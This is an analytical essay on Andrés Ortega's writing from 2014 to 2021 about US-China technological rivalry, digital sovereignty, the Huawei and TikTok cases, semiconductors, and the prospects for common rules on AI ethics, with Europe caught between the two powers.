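# Andrés Ortega on techno-nationalism and the fragmentation of the digital world

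## Andrés Ortega and the race for AI, 2014 to 2018

Andrés Ortega is a Spanish writer and analyst of international affairs. In columns from 2014 onwards and a long study in 2020, he argued that rivalry between the United States and China could split digital technology into two partly incompatible systems, leaving Europe between them and making it harder to agree on common rules for artificial intelligence (AI). His July 2014 column was about the internet and European anger at American spying, not AI, and the contest with China became central to his columns only in 2017 and 2018.

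Ortega came to the subject through journalism and government. According to The Globalist's author page, *Andrés Ortega*, he was for a long time a commentator and editorial writer at El País, Spain's highest-circulation daily, and its correspondent in London and Brussels. He headed the policy unit in the Spanish prime minister's office twice, from 1994 to 1996 and from 2008 to 2011, and in between ran the Spanish edition of the magazine Foreign Policy. From 2014 to 2022 he was a senior research fellow at the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank on international affairs, where he studied technological change and global governance. He now works independently. His columns for the institute take about five minutes to read, and he mostly uses them to connect other people's findings and add his own judgement.

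### The basic terms

Techno-nationalism means treating technology as an instrument of national power, to be protected at home and denied to rivals. The American economist Robert Reich used the word in the title of an Atlantic Monthly article in 1987, when many Americans saw Japan as the main threat to their economy. INSAMER, a Turkish research centre, takes that to be its first use. Later definitions differ in how much weight they give to security. Alex Capri, whose book is discussed in the Asian Century Institute's *Techno-nationalism* (2025), describes a belief that technology policy should serve national security as much as prosperity. *The Rise of Techno-Nationalism*, from the American think tank New America, opposes a stronger version in which security overrides other interests.

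Ortega described the aims of Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing launched in 2015, in an April 2017 column, *Technology: the great Chinese game of go*. China would build national champions in ten high-tech sectors, including robotics, AI and electric cars. Those firms were to dominate the home market within a decade and compete abroad. The country was also to cut its dependence on key foreign technology by 40% by 2020.

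A technology stack is the set of layers that a digital service depends on: chips, networks, cloud computing, operating systems, AI models and applications. The layers matter politically because a country can control one and depend on foreigners for another. *The Splinternet Has Arrived* (Hiebert, 2026) describes governments in Africa, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America that take hardware, software, training and finance from China as one package. They can then run free Chinese AI models on their Chinese networks, and each added layer makes it harder to change supplier.

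Decoupling means deliberately cutting trade, investment, research and supply links between two economies. In the spring of 2018 the Trump administration restricted sales of American high-tech components to ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, and nearly ruined the company. This was selective decoupling, because the measure hit one firm in one sensitive field while trade in most other goods continued.

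A splinternet is an internet that has split into national or regional networks with different rules, services or technical standards. Russia is moving that way. Hiebert reports that early in 2026 the government blocked WhatsApp and Telegram to push people towards Max, a state-backed app without encryption that comes preloaded on new phones.

"Splinternet" originally had nearly the opposite meaning. By Hiebert's account, Clyde Wayne Crews, then director of technology studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, coined it in Forbes in 2001. *Do You Want a New Internet?*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, gives the same magazine and year for his article. In a text published by the Cato Institute, Crews recommended that the internet "splinter and go private". Companies would own separate networks, each with its own rules on privacy and access, and people would choose among them by contract.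 The aim was to avoid government regulation. Crews expected critics to call the idea Balkanisation, the word Ortega used in 2014 to describe governments dividing the network along their borders. Ortega did not use "splinternet" in his columns of July 2014, April 2017, February 2018 or May 2018.

### The internet after Snowden

Ortega published *Geopolitics in the Cloud* on 29 July 2014, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Digitalisation* listing. A year earlier Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), had begun leaking documents on its surveillance. It had since emerged that the NSA had spied on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the Brazilian president, Dilma Rousseff.

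Ortega started from the fact that the "cloud" consists of servers on the ground. Outside China, Russia and a few other powers, most of those servers were in the United States. Of the 50 leading companies in the digital world, 36 were American. ICANN, the organisation that assigns internet domain names, came under Californian law. Ortega called all this an "exorbitant privilege", a phrase economists use about the dollar, and argued that American spying had led other governments to consider withdrawing some of it.

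Ortega noted that Merkel had proposed a European cloud closed to American scrutiny, and that Brazil and Europe had announced a transatlantic fibre-optic cable so that their data need no longer pass through Miami, where it was easy to intercept. Australia, France, India and Malaysia were starting to pass laws on where companies must keep data, a tendency that the analyst Daniel Castro called "data nationalism". At a United Nations conference in Dubai in December 2012, Russia, China, Egypt and Saudi Arabia had wanted to hand the governance of the internet to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The United States and the EU refused, but Ortega wrote that by 2014 the EU was reconsidering, and that the network could fragment if more countries followed China and Russia.

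Most of this was still only planned. Two governments had announced a cable and Merkel had proposed a cloud, which is weak evidence that the internet was fragmenting. Ortega doubted that a European mobile system, another of Merkel's ideas, could succeed without a large company behind it. French senators had complained in a report that Europe was becoming a "digital colony" and wanted the EU to take the lead on an international internet treaty. But Ortega argued in the column that "technological sovereignty" would depend less on the state than on firms and their capacity to innovate, often with public money, an area where Europe lagged.

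Distrust of Washington, much of it among US allies, drives the countries apart in this account, which does not mention AI. China appears as a country that already had its own system and might set an example.

### The race for AI

By April 2017 Ortega had turned to Chinese industrial policy. He compared it to go, the Chinese board game in which players win by surrounding territory, and reported the alarm it was causing in Europe. Chinese investors had bought Kuka, Germany's largest robot maker, the summer before. The European Chamber of Commerce in China complained that its members were under intense pressure to give up advanced technology in return for market access. The Chinese industry minister, Miao Wei, denied that China demanded this, but Ortega sided with the companies. He mistakenly included SoftBank, a Japanese company, among his examples of China's champions.

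Ten months later, Ortega called the contest a Cold War. *A global Cold War over Artificial Intelligence* describes a race between China, the United States and Europe for new technologies, above all AI, that would decide economic and military dominance in the near future. Ortega credited the expression "global tech Cold War" to Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy that had listed it among its ten greatest risks for the year. He was referring to *Risk 3* in Bremmer and Kupchan (2018), dated 2 January.

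Ortega changed Bremmer and Kupchan's account in one important respect by making Europe a contestant. They had described a race between China and the United States, with Europe, Africa, India and Brazil mainly as markets where Chinese and American suppliers would compete for customers. Bremmer and Kupchan also expected the "tech commons" to fragment as states raised barriers to data and foreign equipment. Ortega had written about such fragmentation in 2014 but did not discuss it here.

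Ortega described the United States, China and Europe as pursuing AI in different ways. In the United States, private companies led. The Pentagon and its research agency DARPA were heavily involved, but the military feared falling behind civilian technology and had opened a centre in Silicon Valley to stay close to it. In China, the main push came from the state, which was raising public spending on research while the US government cut its own. Large Chinese platforms also took part, coordinating closely with the authorities, down to the local level. Europe mixed the two approaches.

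Ortega's figures describe the position in 2017 and early 2018. China had the most science and engineering graduates of any country, with 1.6 million in 2017. Its more than 730 million internet users generated data on an unmatched scale, in a market closed to some American platforms. Its national AI strategy, announced in summer 2017, aimed to build an industry worth US$150 billion by 2030. According to a Financial Times calculation, Chinese researchers published more articles on AI in 2016 than researchers in the 28 EU member states, for the first time. The EU still led in the 5% most cited papers, followed by China and then the United States. That ranking seems inconsistent with Ortega's remark that the United States attracted the best talent, and he did not try to reconcile the two.

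His assessment of Europe drew partly on the European Political Strategy Centre, the European Commission's in-house think tank, which had just declared that "Europe is back". Investment in the EU27's technology sector had reached €11.2 billion in 2017, five times the 2011 level. Of the world's top 100 AI research institutions, 32 were European, 30 American and 15 Chinese. Ortega concluded that Europe was "not badly placed", although it had no platforms comparable to Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon, or to Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and would need a different model.

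The concession matters more than Ortega acknowledged. His figures on institutions and papers support the claim that Europe was good at AI research in 2018, but they are much weaker evidence that it was competing with the United States and China. By his own account, China's advantage lay in data from hundreds of millions of users, and the companies that gathered such data at scale were American or Chinese.

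Unequal openness to investment was the main source of friction. Chinese firms could buy technology companies in Europe and the United States, while foreign firms in China faced barriers to investment, weaker protection of intellectual property and growing demands to bring their technology with them. Governments were starting to respond with restrictions of their own. The Pentagon saw Chinese stakes in American AI start-ups as a possible threat to national security. The United States already had a committee to vet foreign investment (CFIUS), and the European Commission had proposed a screening system for the EU. Germany, France and Italy wanted the system, but the Scandinavian countries resisted it as covert protectionism. Ortega also cited World Economic Forum figures, by which AI start-ups around the world attracted US$2.4 billion in 2015, more than eight times the US$282 million of four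 years earlier.

Smaller countries also had a stake in the race, because its outcome would determine the norms they had to follow. Ortega made this point in only half a sentence in February 2018, but his later worries about common rules for AI start from the same point.

He closed with two reservations about his own title. The race might not be zero-sum, and everyone might gain, "albeit some more than others". Companies also might not side with their governments. Google, one of the largest investors in AI, had just announced research centres in China and France. Both reservations are serious, since a cold war in which all sides profit and the leading firms work in both camps has little in common with the original. The second soon looked weaker, when Washington restricted sales to ZTE that spring and its American suppliers could not continue despite their commercial interest in doing so.

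Accounts of the term "AI Cold War" often trace it to *The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All*, an article by Nicholas Thompson and Ian Bremmer published in Wired on 23 October 2018. Ortega's column appeared eight months earlier, on 20 February, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *China* listing, so the idea of a cold war over AI was in print before the Wired article. Ortega did not necessarily coin the term, since his title has the longer form, he said where he had found the image, and others may have written something similar before him. Bremmer co-wrote both the October article and the January text on which Ortega drew.

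### Digital sovereignty

Ortega returned to the question of control in *Digital sovereignty*, dated 29 May 2018 in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Digitalisation* listing. Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, or of the EU, to control the data and technology it depends on. Ortega asked who had any digital sovereignty, and treated the concept as an old idea in a new field, since sovereignty at root means control of one's own destiny.

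Ortega's assessment of Europe was worse than it had been three months before. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, had spoken of "European digital sovereignty" in a speech on AI, knowing that no European country could achieve it alone and that some of his competitors were corporations with bigger research budgets than many states. Ortega noted a growing sense that the big platforms, all American or Chinese, were subjecting Europe to a new colonialism. The usual counterexample was Spotify, the Swedish music service, but it had listed its shares in New York. According to the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, listing in Europe would have required approval from the Swedish government and at least 27 other authorities.

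Europe did have the power to make rules that reached beyond its borders. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, had come into force four days earlier and applied to every company operating in Europe, wherever it was based. Ortega considered this a limited extension of sovereignty. Mark Zuckerberg's appearance before the European Parliament, which Ortega found frustrating and uninformative, suggested some of the limits.

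China had gone furthest. Xi Jinping wanted to make the country a "cyber superpower" and had put respect for "cyber sovereignty" first among four principles for governing the internet worldwide. The Communist Party's idea of sovereignty also included control over information and people. Ortega quoted a party magazine's description of work on online public opinion as the most important task of propaganda. Yet he wrote that China's digital sovereignty was now in doubt. A single American decision about components had crippled ZTE, and the company survived only because Washington and Beijing struck a conditional deal.

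The case is the best evidence in the column because it shows that a state can control some layers of the technology stack without controlling others. Beijing firmly controlled what Chinese people could read and which services they could use, but not the parts inside their phones. Ortega had observed a year earlier that China spent more on imported semiconductors than on imported oil.

He ended by wondering what Jean Bodin, the sixteenth-century French theorist of sovereignty, would have made of this, and suggested that countries were perhaps unavoidably interdependent. ZTE's troubles can also suggest that countries will become less interdependent, because a government that has watched a foreign supplier nearly shut down one of its largest technology companies has a strong reason to reduce its dependence, whatever the expense. By June 2019 Ortega was writing of two opposing ecosystems.

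## How the United States and China could split technology in two, 2019 to 2021

A deal between Washington and Beijing saved ZTE in 2018. A year later the Trump administration moved against Huawei, a much larger company that makes phones and telecommunications networks, and Ortega doubted that a deal could repair the damage this time. In *The US vs. China: towards two opposing ecosystems*, which the Elcano Royal Institute published on 18 June 2019, he described a fight for supremacy that went well beyond trade and could leave the world with two largely incompatible digital ecosystems, one centred on the United States and the other on China. An ecosystem here is a set of technologies, firms and standards that work together.

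### The Huawei case

According to Ortega, Washington was cutting off Huawei's access to apps and to updates for Android, Google's phone operating system. More seriously, it was denying Huawei and other Chinese firms the most advanced chips. Three companies controlled the design and manufacture of these chips worldwide. Huawei had made the most progress in 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, so the measures gave the United States time to catch up. Ortega saw them as an attempt to hold back China as a whole. Democrats and some people in the American technology industry increasingly shared this approach, so it was likely to outlast Trump.

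Ortega expected China to respond by trying to become self-sufficient. Xi Jinping was already talking of "a new Long March". Copying advanced chips was difficult, but China would try to acquire them and other key technologies as soon as possible. Standards would diverge, and some of the supply chains behind the latest phase of globalisation would break. Other countries would then come under pressure. In *The US versus China: the names of things*, published in September 2019, Ortega wrote that a split could cause problems for Europe, Africa, Latin America and the rest of Asia if Washington and Beijing forced them to choose. He wondered whether a new, digital non-aligned movement might form.

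The early steps in this chain are more convincing than the later ones. ZTE's troubles had already given Beijing a strong reason to want its own chips, and the measures against Huawei strengthened it. But self-sufficiency need not produce incompatible standards. A Chinese chip can follow the same standards as an American one, and a Chinese phone network still has to connect calls from abroad. Ortega gave no example of a technical standard on which the two countries had already diverged. He did mention UnionPay, the Chinese card system that competes with Visa, but a shop can accept both.

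Ortega did not expect a total separation, because the two economies were too closely interwoven. China held US$1.2 trillion of American government debt, some 360,000 Chinese students and researchers were in the United States, and companies such as IBM and Apple worried about their business in China. He also thought that a trade deal between Trump and Xi would not undo the damage, since China would draw its lesson about dependence either way. But if China's lesson from the Huawei case is to depend less on the United States, the ties that prevent a complete split should weaken over time. Some were already under strain. Beijing had warned that it could limit exports of rare earths, and some leading American universities were proposing to admit fewer Chinese.

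Europe was caught between the two countries. Macron had proposed a European model between the "enterprise-states" of America and the "state enterprise" of China, but according to Ortega, it had not taken off.

### 5G

Ortega developed this argument at length in *The U.S.-China Race and the Fate of Transatlantic Relations*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank where he had been a visiting researcher. CSIS published it in two parts, on 13 January and 23 April 2020. The Elcano Royal Institute published both parts together in Spanish on 8 July, as *La carrera entre EEUU y China y el futuro de las relaciones transatlánticas*. Ortega started from the view that the United States, though powerful, was too small to deal with China alone and needed allies, above all in Europe. He then examined three fields in which competition between the two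 countries put Europeans in a difficult position.

5G came first because factory equipment, self-driving cars, weapons and much else would run on it. China had leapt ahead. The United States was strong in 5G services and connected devices but had no company able to build the network hardware. Europe had two, Nokia and Ericsson, but their orders from the European market were far smaller than those Chinese suppliers could count on at home.

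Washington warned that Beijing could use Chinese equipment to control or disrupt whatever passed through the networks, and pressed its allies to avoid Huawei. Avoiding Huawei would be expensive for many European operators. They had worked with the company since the previous generation of networks, and competition at home left them with thinner margins than operators had in the protected American market. Spain's Telefónica also had to consider its operations in Germany and Latin America.

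European governments disagreed about how to treat Huawei. Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands were close to restricting it, while Germany preferred strict security standards to a ban on any single company. Ortega considered Britain the decisive case. The United States had threatened to stop sharing intelligence with its English-speaking partners if they used Huawei equipment, but British technicians had found no hidden access for China in it. In the Spanish version of July 2020, Ortega still wrote that Britain did not share the American fears. Less than two weeks later, he cited Britain as the latest ally to restrict the company. The reversal fits his account of countries under pressure to choose sides, although he did not explain Britain's reasons.

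Another idea among American officials was to help Nokia and Ericsson build enough equipment to replace Huawei's. Operators that had already bought Chinese gear would still face high costs. But Ortega thought that American measures had damaged Huawei's prospects and that Europeans were beginning to notice. Whatever its view on spying, an operator choosing a supplier for ten or fifteen years has to consider whether that supplier will still be able to get parts.

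### AI and semiconductors

Ortega quoted Anthony Mullen of the research firm Gartner, who had called AI "a two-horse race between China and the US". Ortega added that Europe was the battleground. In February 2018 he had thought Europe "not badly placed", but now he wrote that it had lost the race for the first wave of AI and should concentrate on later generations.

| Region | Investment in AI, 2016 (US$ billion) |
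|---|---|
| United States | 15–23 |
| China, Japan and South Korea | 8–12 |
| Europe, including the UK | 3–4 |

These figures come from the European Commission's Digital Transformation Monitor and are no more recent than the ones Ortega used for his hopeful 2018 column. Europe's position had not necessarily worsened by 2020, but he now gave weight to money and commercial use rather than to research papers and institutes. He also used a 2019 comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which found that the EU had the talent and research to compete but lagged in funding and adoption. It ranked the United States first and China second, with China apparently improving fastest. Ortega feared that Europe would come to depend on AI models it did not control.

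China was weaker in semiconductors. Only 16% of those it used were made in the country, and only half of those by Chinese firms. The United States was two to three generations ahead in production. Some experts thought China would need at least ten years to catch up, an estimate for which Ortega cited William Carter and William Crumpler of CSIS, writing in October 2019. China had tried for years to make the complex chips needed for leadership in AI, without success. Ortega wrote that "not everything can be copied," and reverse engineering often fails without the know-how of the people who designed and built the original.

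The ten-year estimate seems to conflict with Ortega's warning four months earlier, in September 2019, that an attempt to asphyxiate China technologically might come too late and could make the country self-sufficient "in a relatively short time". The two statements are compatible if China could soon make ordinary chips for itself but would need much longer for the most advanced, though Ortega did not draw that distinction. The timescale matters for policy. Denying China chips gives the United States a good deal of time if China needs a decade to make its own, but if it needs only a few years, American companies lose a large market and Washington loses its leverage for a short delay. In the CSIS paper Ortega recognised that decoupling could bring about the stronger Chinese national push it aimed to stop, but he also wrote that such a push might fail.

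Describing the lead as American also overlooks other chip producers. By Ortega's own account, China could replace American chips only with Taiwanese, South Korean or, to a lesser degree, European ones. The effectiveness of an American ban would therefore depend on companies and governments in those places, which supports his view that Washington needs allies better than most of the arguments he gave.

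### Web services

The United States was strongest in web services, which include cloud computing, through Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Apple. This was also the field where the two powers had competed least. Apart from Apple, neither side's companies had seriously tried to enter the other's market. Ortega expected them to compete in other countries instead. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were investing in start-ups in India and Southeast Asia and becoming more visible in Europe.

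Europe had few large technology companies and depended on foreign systems, so its governments and firms might have to choose between American and Chinese services. Ortega thought the choice was real economically but not politically, because China's values and conduct in technology were too far from Europe's. He also expected friction between Europe and the United States over technology, since Europeans who wanted control of their data would need their own cloud services.

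### Who controls the data

Ortega distinguished three approaches to data. In the United States, large companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon collect enormous amounts of data from their users and make money from it. The EU puts the rights of citizens and consumers first, and its General Data Protection Regulation places the burden of compliance on companies, which may make them less competitive. In China, the state sponsors technology and can obtain citizens' data. Governments that choose among these models are also deciding whether companies, users or the state should own personal data. Ortega expected tremendous consequences for the world economy and geopolitics.

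Some of Ortega's own evidence makes the Chinese and Western approaches to data look more alike. London had almost as many surveillance cameras as Beijing, and more per inhabitant. China had a privacy standard that gave citizens some control over their data, though the government could still demand access. For Ortega, the main difference was that companies operating in China could be forced to hand over data, while American and European companies were not. Yet he later described the US Cloud Act, which lets American law enforcement agencies compel the release of customer data held abroad. Both governments can therefore demand data, and the remaining difference is how they use it. Ortega wrote that China used the information for political control. That difference is still large, but it depends more on courts and laws, which can change, than on who runs the servers.

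### Why Europe would decouple selectively

Ortega thought some selective decoupling had become inevitable for Europe, but much less than the United States was calling for. Europe was reluctant because of its economic ties to China, which was the EU's largest source of imports and its second-largest export market, with trade of about €1 billion a day. The pandemic had just shown how much Europeans relied on Chinese supplies, particularly in health care. Ortega quoted Constanze Stelzenmüller of the Brookings Institution, who argued that Europe depended on global economic integration for its existence and could not opt out.

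Europe was also tied to the United States by investment, shared political values and defence. American companies had three times as much invested in the EU as in the whole of Asia. In March 2019, the European Commission tried to account for all these ties by describing China as at once a partner in cooperation, a negotiating partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival.

Europe had already started to cut some links. The purchase of the robot maker Kuka in 2016 had been its "Sputnik moment". One study found that 64% of Chinese corporate investments in German companies between 2014 and 2017 that involved a stake above 10% went into sectors that Made in China 2025 favoured. In April 2019 the EU approved the Commission's system for screening foreign investment but left the final decision to member states.

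Ortega was less clear about how far selective decoupling should go. He wanted investment screening and a joint study of the risks in Chinese telecommunications equipment, but he did not say which layers of the technology stack Europe should separate. The decision would also not be entirely Europe's, because American restrictions on Huawei had effects worldwide, including on European operators whose own governments had decided nothing.

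### Was it a cold war?

Ortega used "cold war" in a title in February 2018, but by September 2019 he thought people were misusing the term and forgetting what the original had involved. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly balanced nuclear and conventional forces, fought through third parties, led rival blocs and stood for opposing economic systems. In his view, the rivalry with China involved no comparable military balance, no policy of blocs and, at least so far, no ideological competition. The Cold War doctrines of containment and mutual deterrence did not fit. He suggested "interdependent rivalry" but conceded that nobody had yet found the right name.

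In the CSIS paper, Ortega also wrote that American strategy was meant to produce competition with interdependence, and that the United States would go on trading with China in many areas. He still sometimes used Cold War imagery, as in his column for the thirtieth anniversary of the fall of the Berlin Wall, *1989, 30 years on: from the Iron Curtain to digital curtains*.

In September 2019 Ortega wrote that China was not trying to export its political model, though it favoured authoritarian regimes. This was one of his reasons for rejecting the comparison with the cold war. By January 2020 he was writing that China used its surveillance technology to export "digital authoritarianism", and that 64 states had Chinese AI surveillance systems, some of them developed with help from Western companies. In October 2020 he published a column called *Ideology also plays a role in relations with China*.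 Once he accepted that ideology played a role, his case against the comparison rested mainly on economics.

His position on export controls also rested on economics. During the Cold War, Western governments coordinated through a committee called CoCom to keep military technology, and civilian technology with military uses, from the Soviet bloc. Some American officials had suggested reviving such controls. Ortega considered this unrealistic because China was far more important to the world economy than the Soviet Union had ever been. Dependence was mutual, and Europe had far closer technological ties with China than it had ever had with Moscow, so Europeans would resist.

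Ortega proposed building on the Wassenaar Arrangement instead. Its members, who then numbered 42, had used it since 1996 to make sales of conventional arms and dual-use technology more transparent and to keep these goods from dangerous buyers. Randall Schriver, a former senior Pentagon official, objected that the arrangement did not protect the innovation base of the United States and its allies well enough. Ortega reported this objection but did not really answer it.

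Ortega's argument against CoCom is strong when applied to a general embargo, because too many companies in too many countries would lose too much. It is weaker against narrow controls on a few products that China cannot make or easily buy elsewhere. Integration works in Washington's favour in those cases, as the ZTE case had shown, because no Soviet manufacturer could have come to depend on American parts in that way. Ortega knew this, since he described the interdependence as asymmetrical and the chip gap as wide. But he treated integration chiefly as a reason controls would fail, and gave less thought to whether it might make some of them unusually effective.

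### India and TikTok

At the end of June 2020, India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, including WeChat and Weibo. Indian and Chinese troops had recently clashed on their disputed Himalayan border, and few analysts doubted that the ban was connected to the clash. Ortega had written a year earlier that India's position would soon be decisive. He examined the ban in *The TikTok war*, dated 21 July 2020.

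The Indian government said the apps endangered the country's sovereignty and security and could pass users' data to Beijing. TikTok answered that it stored its data in the United States, with a copy in Singapore, and Ortega noted that nobody had produced evidence to the contrary. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, stood to lose little revenue, since less than 1% had come from India the year before, but the app had about 200 million downloads there, more than in any other country. Apps provide data for developing AI, including facial recognition, and Ortega thought they also mattered in the contest over global technology standards. If other countries followed India, they would undermine the "digital Silk Road", Beijing's programme for extending its technology abroad.

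The United States was also considering a ban, and might put TikTok on a blacklist that would prevent the app from adapting to new versions of Apple's and Google's operating systems. Huawei had faced the same kind of measure a year before, so control of one layer of the technology stack was again being used against a company in another layer.

The Globalist ran a harsher version five days later. *Welcome to the TikTok Wars* defends India's right to act before it has proof and warns of "Chinese data sucking shenanigans". According to a note, the article is based on the Elcano text, so some of the wording may be an editor's. Both versions attribute the ban partly to India's wish for its own app industry, which the Elcano column calls "tech-nationalism" and The Globalist calls "techno-nationalism". That motive doesn't fit neatly into a picture of two ecosystems, because India was shutting out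 one side without necessarily joining the other. If more large countries did the same, the result would be a patchwork of national markets.

### Patriotism and re-globalisation

The same difficulty recurs in *Economic patriotism: understandable but dangerous*, from February 2021. Joe Biden had replaced Trump and was reserving some federal purchases for American companies, which annoyed Europe and Canada. The French government had stopped a Canadian company, Couche-Tard, from buying the supermarket group Carrefour, and Spain was deciding whether to let an Australian fund take a stake in the energy company Naturgy. Governments had begun to protect their companies from friendly countries as well as rivals, and China was neither the buyer nor the main loser in any of these cases.

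Ortega accepted that countries must sometimes defend strategic businesses, especially when a crisis has made them cheap. He worried that the habit would outlast the pandemic and turn into general protectionism. He also wrote of a "technological patriotism", directed mainly against China, that risked decoupling. The column's strongest warning, about "complete digital disintegration", is a quotation from a report by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China and the research institute Merics.

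In the 2020 working paper, Ortega had thought the pandemic might bring some separation from China as part of a wider deglobalisation. By 1 June 2021, when *Re-globalisation with hiccups* appeared, he had changed his mind. Trade and investment were recovering faster than expected. He wrote that a "more protectionist, more nationalist, more regionalised" form of globalisation was coming, "including in the digital realm". Companies that had relied on just-in-time deliveries would keep stocks in case of disruption and shorten their most important supply chains.

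Semiconductors were the clearest example. A shortage had slowed car factories around the world, including in Spain, and exposed how much everyone relied on Taiwanese manufacturers, above all TSMC. China depended on them too. TSMC and Samsung were building plants in the United States, and Intel was adding two in Arizona, but an advanced plant cost around US$20 billion and took years to build. Europe had once been a serious producer of advanced chips but had let its lead slip. Ortega wondered whether it might now try an "Airbus for semiconductors".

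## What a divided digital world means for common rules on AI

Europe lagged in chips, cloud services and AI, but it could still make foreign companies that wanted European customers obey its rules. In his 2020 study of the US-China race, Ortega wrote that making rules is a form of power and that states were starting to fight over technical standards. He expected China to benefit if the United States and Europe quarrelled about rules.

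### Rules as power

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets one company's equipment work with another's. Companies whose designs go into a standard have a head start over those that must adapt to it. According to Ortega, Chinese firms were shaping new standards for facial recognition and surveillance at the United Nations, and Beijing was using the appeal of its Belt and Road investments to win favourable policies in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. He wanted the United States and Europe to consider working with Japan, Australia and other like-minded countries to promote alternatives.

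This danger differs from the two incompatible ecosystems Ortega described in 2019. If Chinese companies prevail at the UN, there will be a single standard that suits Chinese products. A rival Western standard might prevent that, but it could also produce the split he feared.

Ortega's clearest example of incompatible rules concerns data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people control over their personal data. In China, by his account, Chinese and foreign companies alike must hand over data carried on 5G networks if the government asks, even when the data are European. Under a principle of "information sovereignty", companies must also keep data about Chinese citizens inside the country. A company with customers in both places cannot fully satisfy both governments with one system. It is safest to run two systems that exchange as little data as possible, so different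 laws can split the network even where the equipment is compatible.

The GDPR had become a model for other countries, California, and American companies that wanted to keep operating in Europe. Ortega still doubted that the EU could become a regulatory superpower, because it would also have to be a real digital power. *European Digital Sovereignty: From Naïveté to Sustainability?*, an article in the Network Law Review, argues more harshly that two decades of EU rule-making extended European law abroad while leaving Europe dependent on foreign technology.

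I think the doubt applies more to technical standards than to privacy. Companies obey the GDPR because the European market is large, no matter who built their servers. Standards depend more on the engineers and companies that develop the equipment. In *European digital sovereignty: the EU had it, but did not retain it* (July 2021), Ortega recalled that in the 1990s the EU had dominated second- and third-generation mobile telephony and made 30% of the world's semiconductors. That industry gave the EU a say in technical standards that it cannot get from privacy law alone.

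Xi Jinping also proposed four principles for governing the internet as a whole: respecting cyber sovereignty, safeguarding peace and security, cooperating openly, and building good order. Most governments could accept the last three, but cyber sovereignty is contentious because it lets each state decide what security and order require on its own networks. Ortega saw a desire for control behind the principles, both in China and abroad. China was also seeking Russian support for its positions on internet rules and cybercrime.

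### Agreement on AI ethics

Ortega saw more room for cooperation on AI ethics than on data. One reason he gave in the study was that China had backed the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation made up mostly of rich democracies. China backed them only indirectly, by signing a G20 text that drew on them, which ministers approved in Japan in June 2019 and which Russia and Saudi Arabia also signed. The 42 countries that signed the OECD principles themselves, in May 2019, were the organisation's 36 members at the time plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

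Ortega examined proposals on AI ethics in *Geopolítica de la ética en Inteligencia Artificial*, a working paper dated 9 January 2020 and signed Ortega Klein. Governments, companies and professional bodies had produced almost 90 sets of these proposals by early 2019. Ortega found that they largely agreed that AI should serve people, respect their autonomy, avoid harm, treat them fairly and be explainable. He thought a contest for influence lay behind this agreement and would intensify once governments turned the principles into regulation.

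China's contribution was the 15-point Beijing AI Principles. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence drew them up with the country's leading universities and technology companies, with support from the science ministry. They call for sufficient respect for privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and human rights. Ortega took the document as a sign that China was willing to debate these questions, at least abroad and in some circles at home. He also called China a digital surveillance state with a totalitarian ideology, and wrote that some regimes were using the ethics race to protect themselves from criticism.

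If a surveillance state can endorse human rights in AI, its endorsement is weak evidence of how it will use the technology. Ortega drew on Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, who had argued that most of the proposals were vague and didn't resolve political disputes over what words like "fairness" and "privacy" mean. Ortega expected those disputes to surface when engineers built the principles into systems.

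Ortega found the most complete account of how they might do so in the work of the IEEE, an international association of engineers. It proposed that designers identify the norms of the community where a system will operate, write those norms into the software, and then check whether the system conforms to them. It also proposed 14 standards and called for certification authorities. But because the method starts from the norms of a particular community, two teams could follow it faithfully in two countries, under the same G20 principles, and produce systems that behave quite differently.

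Two designers could both say that they put people first and still disagree about facial recognition in schools. Ortega cited Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor and former head of Google China, who describes the Chinese approach as "techno-utilitarian", meaning that it puts the greatest good of the greatest number ahead of individual rights. Lee suggests this helps explain why Chinese consumers worry less about cameras that detect inattentive pupils. A designer in Beijing might regard such a system as beneficial, while one in Berlin might reject it as an invasion of the pupils' privacy.

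Ortega discussed Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hamburg who rejects the idea that non-liberal societies cannot innovate responsibly, and he did not conclude that only Western ethics would do. Wong points to the Confucian idea of *minben*, which makes rulers responsible for the people's welfare, though in a paternalistic way. Wong also recognises that if more traditions are included, somebody still has to decide which value comes first when two conflict. Neither the G20 text nor Ortega settled that question.

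The United States and Europe also differ from each other on AI. Ortega described the American approach as concerned more with risk, the European one with privacy and precaution, and the Chinese one with state surveillance. In August 2019 Germany, France and Japan started a joint research programme on "human-centred" AI, with an initial €7.4 million. Some observers took it as a sign of a split with the United States as well as China. The sum is small, but the partnership doesn't fit well with the idea of a world divided into two camps.

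Companies were also trying to influence the rules. Ortega thought they could contribute practical experience, but he was suspicious of some of their funding for AI ethics. Google alone had given £17 million to the University of Oxford, and he argued that people who demand transparency in AI should also demand it in the funding of AI ethics. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 86% of executives admitted seeing ethically questionable uses of AI in their own company in the previous two or three years. Companies preferred to regulate themselves, which Ortega considered insufficient.

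Ortega concluded that the United States and Europe had to agree on a practical basis for regulation, or others would fill the vacuum. But two governments that disagree will usually each write their own rules, so there may be no vacuum to fill. The EU wrote the GDPR without American agreement, and it spread anyway. Ortega's warning is more convincing for countries that have few rules of their own and buy complete surveillance systems from abroad, because they then adopt the supplier's choices in practice.

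### Compatible rules and the Privacy Shield

Ortega wanted the United States and Europe to adopt shared principles and interoperable rules rather than identical laws. Their rules could differ but would be compatible enough for companies and data to move between them. He thought AI was the best place to start, particularly the design stage, where the European Commission was promoting "ethics by design". Under this approach, developers consider ethical guidelines from the beginning instead of checking a finished product against them.

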